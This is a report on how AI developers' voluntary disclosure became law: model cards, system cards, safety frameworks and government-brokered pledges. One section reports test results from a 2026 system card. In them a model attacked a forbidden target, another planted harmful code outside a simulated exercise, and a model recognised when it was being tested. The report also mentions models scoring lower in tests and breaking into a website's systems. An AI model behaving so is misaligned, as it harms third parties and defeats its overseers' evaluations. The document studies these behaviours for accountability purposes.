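# AI transparency and disclosure: from voluntary practice to legal duty

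## What disclosure means in AI and how a practice becomes a norm

AI disclosure means giving people outside a company information they could not otherwise get about its AI models, safety practices or incidents. Companies that train large models began doing this voluntarily, in documents published alongside new models. Several later promised governments that they would continue. The European Union and several US states have since turned parts of the practice into mandates, which are legal duties to disclose with penalties for failing to.

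Most of these promises and laws concern the largest models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. California's disclosure law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. The EU AI Act has a broader category, the general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many products.

### Why outsiders depend on developers

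Usually only a model's developer knows what data was used to train it, which safety problems came up during development and how it performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that began with the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, calls this an information asymmetry and counts it among the main obstacles to sound AI policy.

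Independent research can only partly make up for what companies don't disclose. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so almost nobody can repeat the work to check it. Researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but Bengio and colleagues find that test scores are poor predictors of behaviour in real use, and that models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere. Outsiders also cannot freely test a model that a company keeps to itself. Leading companies have internal models more capable than anything they sell, and they may use these in their own business, often before or without a public release, which is known as internal deployment.

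Companies have legitimate reasons for saying little. They want to protect intellectual property and keep rivals from copying them. Security is another reason, since criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone break it. But silence can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted material without a licence. *Unmitigated?* (2026) describes this problem among the world's largest companies, most of which acknowledge no AI risks in public, so outsiders cannot tell which of them manage those risks well and which do not manage them at all. Companies that do disclose risks gain little credit and may invite criticism.

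### The kinds of disclosure

A model card is a short standard document that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report on a model's capabilities, risk tests and safeguards, published when the model is released. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model.

A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The promises usually take an if-then form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and restrict access. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

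Incident reporting means informing an authority or the public that a model caused harm or escaped its developer's control. Training-data disclosure covers where the data came from and how the company processed it. It matters for safety as well as copyright because filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies describe the capabilities of the models they deploy internally, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them, with sensitive details redacted.

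Disclosures also vary in audience. Anyone can read a public disclosure, while a regulator disclosure goes to an authority in confidence. Either can become transparency theater, which looks like accountability but doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

### Habits, norms and legal rules

Many companies publish system cards, but this does not show that anyone expects them to. Watching films illustrates the difference between a habit, a norm and a law. Someone who watches a film every Friday has a habit, and nobody minds if they skip a week. Someone who gives away the ending breaks a norm, and their friends feel justified in being annoyed. Streaming the film without paying breaks US law, but Jurkovich (2019) recalls in *What Isn't a Norm?* that nobody in her college dormitory thought worse of a person for it.

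A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor ought to behave. For Jurkovich, it has three parts: a particular actor, a particular action and a sense that the actor ought to do it. A community must share all three, and they must be specific enough for people to identify a violator. "AI should be transparent" is too vague because it names no actor or action, so she would class it as a moral principle. "A company that releases a frontier model ought to publish a system card the same day" has the right form, but whether enough people hold it is a question of fact.

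The "ought" must also be an obligation. People admire a neighbour who gives to charity but do not shame one who gives nothing, so giving is praiseworthy but optional. Publishing a thorough system card may be optional in the same way, even if it wins a developer praise. Praise for developers who publish is therefore poor evidence of a norm unless people also criticise those who do not.

In national security, too, a legal duty can exist without a matching norm. The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture, but in a 2016 Reuters poll that Jurkovich cites, 63 percent of Americans called torture "often" or "sometimes" justified. Likewise, a disclosure statute does not by itself show that developers or the public think secrecy is wrong.

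### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the most widely used account of how norms arise, based on cases such as votes for women and the laws of war. It describes a life cycle of emergence, rapid spread (called a cascade), and internalization.

Norms emerge when norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper behaviour, set out to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain what motivates such people without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and putting the norm into written rules usually helps because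 it makes clear what counts as a violation.

A norm reaches a tipping point once enough actors adopt it. Among states, this has rarely happened before about a third have done so. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Who adopts the norm also matters. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 probably mattered more than that of a country with none. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out.

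During the cascade, peer pressure takes over from persuasion. States that faced no domestic campaign for women's suffrage still adopted it because they wanted to look legitimate, to belong or to be well thought of. In the final stage, actors internalize the norm and stop treating compliance as a choice. Professional training and repetition do much to bring this about. An internalized norm is powerful but hard to observe, since nobody argues for it. Many proposed norms never get that far. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery, but it never reached a tipping point.

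The theory needs care when applied to companies. There are nearly two hundred states but only a small number of frontier developers, so a third of the developers might be four or five firms, too few for the count to mean much. Which firms comply matters more. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without it, and by that standard a leading developer that stays silent about its strongest model does more damage than several small ones. Written rules usually help start a cascade, but women's suffrage spread before any international body had adopted it, so the date of a law does not show when the norm took hold.

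In 1997 the political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed measuring a norm's strength by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how clearly the rule states what to do and when. Durability is how long the rule has lasted and how well it has withstood challenges, and concordance is how widely actors endorse it in their statements and agreements. A duty to publish on release day is more specific than a promise of openness. Safety frameworks are less specific than they could be because companies choose different risks and thresholds, which makes a breach hard to identify.

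Legro deliberately left behaviour out of his measures, because a norm defined by compliance cannot also explain compliance. Other scholars include behaviour, along with a norm's legal status. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that these different measures have often produced competing conclusions about how robust a norm is.

### What a violation can reveal

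The best-known argument that breaches can count in favour of a norm comes from the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The case concerned US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The Court had to apply customary international law, which grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. States intervene in each other's affairs fairly often, which might mean that no customary rule against intervention exists.

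The International Court of Justice answered that it is enough for states to generally act in line with the rule and generally treat departures as breaches, even if their practice does not conform perfectly. The only legal justification the United States gave was collective self-defence, the right to help another state under armed attack, which is an exception within the rule against using force. The Court reasoned that a state that appeals to such an exception confirms the rule, whether or not the exception covers its conduct. It went on to reject the American defence. If the United States had claimed a new right to intervene and other states had accepted the claim, the rule itself might have begun to change. The Court also found that declarations that a rule exists do not establish it unless states' practice confirms them.

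In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) similarly found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims. Norms stay robust when the dispute is over how to apply them, provided it does not become permanent.

If a developer releases a model without a system card and explains that the release was only a limited preview, it still accepts that a full release would need one. If it instead calls system cards pointless paperwork, it is challenging the rule itself. A developer that uses the preview excuse for every release has in effect stopped following the rule, even if it claims to accept it.

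Jurkovich puts less trust in explanations. People also use the language of duty to justify optional good deeds, so she holds that a verbal justification is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a norm, and that the reaction to a violation is the evidence that counts. Her main examples are reasons for doing something good, though, and an excuse for failing to do it is stronger evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the American explanations of why US forces had to keep land mines in South Korea. Those explanations would have been unnecessary if nobody had expected a ban. Still, a press office can easily produce an excuse, so it is safer to look at the reaction too.

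### The case for self-interest

A simpler account explains common practice without norms. In *A Theory of Customary International Law*, the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner examined four traditional areas of customary law, including diplomatic immunity and the rights of neutral states. They concluded that most of the supposed rules reflect a coincidence of interest, where each state did what suited it and observers mistook the pattern for a rule. They attributed the rest to coercion or to repeated dealings between pairs of states, in which each side cooperates because the other can retaliate.

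AI companies could fit this description. A developer may publish test results to attract customers, or a safety framework to head off stricter regulation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they reveal, gives this account some support. Every company it assessed publishes its terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court. The companies scored 32 percent on disclosing their models' risks, and they reveal less about risks than about capabilities. However, a new norm could produce the same pattern if companies followed it only where compliance was easy.

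The two accounts overlap because, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe, following a norm can be self-interested. If investors and recruits shun secretive companies, openness benefits a company because those people expect it. The accounts differ on whether companies would still publish if nobody thought they ought to.

Five tests help to separate the accounts. The first is how widely companies comply, which matters both for the tipping point and for the Court's idea of general practice. The second is whether they comply even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, which a coincidence of interest cannot explain. The third, suggested by the Nicaragua reasoning, is how companies explain non-compliance, and the fourth, suggested by Jurkovich, is how others react to it. The fifth is whether a breach has consequences, since disapproval without them is unlikely to change what a company does.

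| Test | Prediction if disclosure is a norm | Prediction if companies act only from self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do companies comply? | Most do, including some with little to gain | Those that benefit do |
| Do they comply when it is costly? | They publish unflattering results, and finish the report even if the release has to wait | They publish less as the news gets worse |
| How do they explain non-compliance? | They offer excuses that accept the rule | They stay silent or cite business reasons, unless an excuse is useful |
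| How do others react? | Even people with no stake treat the lapse as wrong | Only those who lose by it object |
| Does a breach have consequences? | The company loses trust, staff or business even where no law applies | It loses little unless a law or contract imposes a penalty |

Wide compliance alone is weak evidence of a norm, because both accounts predict it wherever companies give up little by publishing. Compliance is better evidence when companies give up something to comply, and so is criticism from people who have nothing to gain. Mandates make this evidence harder to interpret, because a company that reports under threat of a fine may be following a norm or avoiding the fine, and the document looks the same either way. Disclosures that companies made before a duty applied to them, or that go beyond what it requires, are more informative.

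## What AI companies publish about their models

Researchers at universities, Google and Microsoft proposed the first kinds of AI disclosure in 2018 because they were worried about biased software. Disclosures about weapons and hacking came later.

### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting machine learning datasets the way the electronics industry documents components. Every electronic component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had nothing comparable, although a model picks up the faults of its data. The proposed datasheet is a list of questions about why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Some of the questions are uncomfortable,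 such as who funded the work, how much the creators paid crowdworkers, and whether the people in the data consented.

Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting data, while they could still change their plans. They opposed automating the answers because this would remove the need to think. They also cautioned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The comparison with electronics is weak here. International standards govern how manufacturers test a capacitor, and a buyer can measure the part, but the buyer of an AI model rarely sees its training data.

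Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, applied the same idea to trained models. They proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model, when, and what type it is.
- Intended use: what it is for, and which uses are out of scope.
- Factors: what might affect its performance, such as a person's age or skin type, the camera or the lighting.
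- Metrics: how the developer measured performance, and why in that way.
- Evaluation data: what the developer tested it on.
- Training data: what it learned from.
- Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know.

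One of the example model cards by Mitchell and colleagues covers a detector of smiles in photographs. They recommend it for uses such as finding happy pictures in an album, but not for detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only how a face looked. Breaking down the results by age and gender showed a problem that an overall score would have hidden. When the detector reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it was best suited to tasks where finding a smile matters more than establishing that there isn't one. The card also notes that they had no data on skin type, a known source of errors.

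In their original proposal for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might be unable to share details of proprietary training data. In that case, they asked for at least the distribution of groups within the data. They also warned that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it, and recommended outside audits in addition to the cards.

### What developers filled in

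Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, made the model card routine. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes how the company published guidance and training materials and displayed each model's README, the file that introduces it, under the label "Model Card". A count of model cards on the site therefore includes README files.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the models on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of 74,970 models, only 32,111 (about 43 percent) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The study then used keywords to detect which sections of the cards developers had filled in.

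| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had trained the model, but few gave its limitations or test results. Training descriptions are easy to write and useful to other engineers, while a list of faults may put people off. Over time, the share of cards with a training section rose and the share with a limitations section fell. Of the few sections on environmental impact, about 85 percent seem to have come straight from model-building software, the kind of automation that Gebru and colleagues opposed.

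*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a later check of 100 cards from the same site. More than 90 percent included evaluation metrics, but only about a fifth covered interpretability, or how well people can explain a model's outputs. The samples are too different to show that cards have improved, but in both, developers wrote more about how a model is built than about how it might fail.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

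In February 2019 OpenAI, which later launched ChatGPT, announced a text generator called GPT-2. The company described the training data and published the model's size, 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). But it released only a version less than a tenth as large, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months while it and outside researchers looked for signs of abuse. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

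Critics called the delay a publicity stunt and complained that it kept researchers from checking the work. The delay also did not keep the technology out of circulation, since two researchers from Brown University released their own replica in August. Still, OpenAI had publicly explained why it was withholding a model and what would change its mind, which the model card template did not ask for.

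In 2020, OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, the compute used to train it and the mix of its training data. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, customers could pay to use the model, but OpenAI withheld its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because withholding the same facts serves both.

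OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 report, a format it had used in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2. More than fifty outside experts had tried to get harmful output from early versions of GPT-4, and the card shows some of the output they obtained next to the final model's answers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. It found the model ineffective at this but did not have access to the final version. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about GPT-4's risks but almost nothing about how it had built the model.

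Rivals now withhold the same details. Anthropic published a lengthy system card with its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models in 2026, but an article about the release, *Behold Mythos!*, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

### The first safety frameworks

Unlike a system card, a safety framework covers models a company has not yet built. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defines AI Safety Levels based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would need tighter security and stricter conditions for release. Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities.

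OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, a rule the company rewrote in 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, other companies promised governments that they would write their own frameworks.

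These frameworks made it possible to hold a company to what it had said before it knew how a model would turn out. However, many thresholds depended on words such as "substantially", and the company that wanted to sell the model also decided whether the model had crossed them. Because of the frameworks, companies also had to explain in their system cards which level a new model had reached.

### A system card from September 2026

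OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model. The card is an example of the current system card format.

Under its framework, OpenAI had to establish whether Astra could help a novice produce a known biological threat. It tested Astra on four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared the scores with those of experts. On 322 virology questions, Astra scored 56 percent, while an expert at the 80th percentile would score about 31 percent. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four sets, so OpenAI treated it as "High" risk. It passed one of the three only because OpenAI counted its many refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating it, which raised its score from 63 to 90 percent against a threshold of 80. Astra stayed below all four thresholds for "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert design a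 new threat. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided. OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used web browser without giving it advice. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. In separate tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI does not name the browser, to protect systems that may still have the flaws, so readers cannot work out why the results differ.

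Outside testing also gave a less favourable picture of Astra's behaviour than one of OpenAI's own tests. In OpenAI's test, a model faced a nearly impossible hacking task next to an easier target that it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then gave Astra a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to plant harmful code in other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

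These evaluators worked under tight limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. In 41 percent of Apollo's samples at one setting, Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence in either direction. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem across the industry, as more models can now distinguish tests from real use.

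As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs scan conversations about biology and hacking and block dangerous answers, and another system monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can pause its work. OpenAI places fewer restrictions on security researchers it has vetted. It admits that the monitoring may miss misbehaviour or act too late. OpenAI has published a summary of its internal report on the safeguards for severe risks. The full report contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leaders used the full report when they decided to release the model, so the public cannot fully retrace their decision.

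How far readers can check the rest depends on the claim.

| Claim | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|
| Score on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers | Yes, by paying to run the test |
| Scores on public hacking tests | Hardly, because ordinary accounts run into refusals |
| Results from OpenAI's private tests, such as a simulation of 54,218 staff coding tasks | No |
| Findings of outside evaluators | Partly, since the evaluators are named and could object to a false summary |
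| Description of the training data | No |

The problem with the hacking scores comes from the safeguards. With standard access, Astra completed only 2.4 percent of requests to write a working demonstration of a software attack, compared with 92 percent for vetted users. Even checkable figures can be wrong at first. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test, and noted the change at the top of the card.

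The Astra card is far larger than the 2019 template, with more than 75 figures, some of them for two smaller models that OpenAI added later. It also covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside tests, for which the template had no sections. But it has no section on intended use and none comparing performance by race or gender, both of which Mitchell and colleagues considered basic. OpenAI describes the contents of the training data in a single sentence, saying that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. That is less than the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues set for proprietary data.

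The card's purpose has changed too. Mitchell and colleagues assumed that a developer would write a card after a careful review had found the model's benefits greater than its risks. Their card helps a customer decide whether the model suits a task. The Astra card is largely OpenAI's case that releasing the model was safe enough, which gives the company a reason to present the evidence favourably. OpenAI did include the British findings, and it disclosed near the top that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A company following a disclosure norm would publish such bad news, but California's law was already in force, so the disclosures are weaker evidence of such a norm than they would have been in 2023.

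### How the practice spread

Imitation is the best-documented explanation for these publications. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it added a model card and credited Mitchell and colleagues as the inspiration. Anthropic called its own documents model cards until 2025, when it switched to OpenAI's term, "system card". By 2026 the two companies were publishing at nearly the same time, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated two days before OpenAI's for Astra. METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, encouraged the copying in September 2023 by promoting responsible scaling policies to the whole industry, much as a norm entrepreneur would. Google DeepMind acknowledged the wider discussion of such policies in its first safety framework.

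Staff also moved between the organisations involved. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some had worked on GPT-2. Mitchell left Google and joined Hugging Face in 2021. They may plausibly have taken their habits with them, but Hugging Face was already hosting model cards in 2020, so Mitchell's arrival cannot explain why it started.

An experiment on customer demand for documentation had mixed results. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. For 16 of the models, downloads rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 48). For the other 26, which got their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by about 2 percent, no more than in the comparison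 group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect, but this is not very convincing, because the three weeks for the other 16 models also included Thanksgiving. People who download free models may also want instructions more than disclosure, and the experiment does not show what the paying customers of OpenAI or Anthropic look for.

It is harder to assess whether companies published information because they expected regulation. Gebru and colleagues noted that some answers in a datasheet would also help show whether a dataset complied with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, so researchers were considering regulation from the beginning. But model cards appeared more than two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so that law is unlikely to have prompted them. It could have influenced the first safety frameworks, which Anthropic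 and OpenAI published in late 2023 while the EU was negotiating its rules for general-purpose models. The dates alone don't show whether it did, because a company copying a rival might have published at the same time as one preparing for regulation.

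## Voluntary pledges brokered by governments

By mid-2023 several leading developers were publishing model cards or system cards, mostly without having promised to. Governments then obtained such promises, none of them legally binding, three times in ten months: at the White House, through the G7 group of rich democracies, and at a summit in Seoul.

### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

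In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model they released to the public. The report should describe the safety tests and their results, any of the model's limitations that affect how people should use it, and its effects on problems such as bias. Companies could hold back findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. OpenAI was already publishing something close to this, so it had to change little to keep the promise.

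The commitments covered only generative models more powerful than the industry's leading models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 at the time. Under a strict reading, a company whose models always trailed the leaders would never have to produce a report. The commitments set no deadline, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

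*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the commitments on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

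A low score on any commitment except the sixth could mean that a company broke its promise or only that it didn't disclose what it did. The researchers point out that the sixth was the only one of the eight that required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero for that commitment.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The group was more international than the signatories of the White House commitments and included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

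Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to disclose how it applied the framework, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government. Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

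The summit organisers set up no body to enforce the pledge, but the deadline made its main promise easy to check. METR, the nonprofit that had promoted such frameworks in 2023, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, when the pledge had twenty signatories. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in about the last week before the Paris summit opened. That timing is good evidence that the pledge, and not only the companies' own plans, led them to publish.

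In 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have reached only 52 percent. These scores show that the frameworks were weak, but they don't mean that the signatories broke their promises, because they never promised to meet SaferAI's criteria.

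### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

G7 leaders agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on October 30, 2023, as part of a process they had begun in Hiroshima that May. It lists eleven actions for companies. The third, worded much like the White House commitments, is to publish transparency reports for all significant new releases. Others include sharing information about incidents and disclosing risk management policies. The code had no list of signatories and no deadline, so at first nobody could say which companies had accepted it.

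The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor the application of its Hiroshima AI Code. After a pilot in 2024, the OECD launched a reporting framework on February 7, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, thirteen companies committed to take part at the launch, with reports due by April 15.

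The first version, set out in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | An example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the company tests a model before it leaves development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects the weights of unreleased models |
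| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes its models' capabilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it reports incidents publicly |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI output |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | What it does to limit environmental harm |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy programmes |

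A company answers every question on an online form, mostly in free text of any length, and attests that the information is true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the whole report on its website under the company's name. The company should file again at least every twelve months.

Before listing a company, OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they do not assess whether the answers are true. They may ask for supporting information that stays out of the public report, and they can delist an organisation if its information proves inaccurate or its conduct doesn't match its report. But since they don't check the substance, someone else would presumably have to notice the problem first.

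In May 2026 the OECD introduced version 2.0, aimed especially at smaller firms. Its questions are more structured and differ for companies that develop models, build applications or simply use AI. It also takes account of AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026).

### Who has filed

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 through November. All thirteen companies that committed at the launch filed in the first year, although Amazon's report appeared more than six months after the deadline. Many of the other filers do not develop large models. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, filed in 2026, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has filed twice.

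| Developer | 2025 report published | 2026 report published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 15 | October 2 |
| Microsoft | April 15 | October 2 |
| OpenAI | April 15 | October 2 |
| Google | April 18 | October 2 (apparently) |
| Amazon | October 31 | None, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | None | October 2 |
| Mistral AI | None | None, despite a pledge |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

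Chinese developers have not filed either, but most are ineligible. A participant must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. Meta and xAI are eligible but have not filed.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again in 2026. By the end of November, the other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had all gone more than twelve months without filing. Well under half of the organisations that pledged in May to use the new version had a report on the site by then. These rates are low for a practice that companies supposedly regard as an obligation, since filing is free and nobody grades the answers. The leading developers were more reliable, and four of the five that filed in 2025 filed again.

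### How comparable the answers are

The OECD (2026) describes the reports as "comparable information" on companies' practices. Question 3d from the first cycle gives reason to doubt this. It concerns whether the company provides information about the sources of its training data, including the people who label it.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company's system cards contain only general information about its data because of "trade secret sensitivities". Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the "Model Report" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website that Anthropic can change at any time. Neither report names any source of data, and only OpenAI's gives a reason for withholding detail. A reader who wants to compare the two companies has to look through their other publications.

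Question 3a, on whether companies publish documentation about their models, produced more useful answers. Anthropic stated that it publishes a model card, system card or addendum with each model release. OpenAI stated that it typically does so for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. Anthropic's stated practice is stricter, and an outsider can check it against a list of releases, whereas OpenAI decides for itself which releases qualify.

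Such specific answers were rare. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most organisations did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Anthropic's report ran to 10 pages, OpenAI's to 30 and Microsoft's to 60.

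The questionnaire is part of the problem, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy. But Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and relied on links to their own documents, even though they had ample staff to write detailed answers. Companies may not want closer comparison, since it could expose gaps in their practices. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring or ranking the reports, organisations that had submitted them objected.

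Bogen and colleagues found that completing the form could help companies consolidate their policies and settle who was responsible for what. The OECD's own review, published in September 2025, found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that many companies in that review cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A voluntary report may therefore partly describe a company's preparations for mandatory reporting.

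### The American accord of 2026

The Trump administration has also taken up voluntary pledges, but these give the public much less information. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, as reported in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). This is regulator disclosure, and a company can refuse. Google, Microsoft and xAI were already giving models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, according to The Next Web.

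In August, several technology companies went to Washington to review draft rules for this vetting. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the rules and would share the details only with selected companies. Without the rules, outsiders cannot tell what it means for a model to have been vetted.

The broader self-regulatory framework followed on September 29, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign this one.

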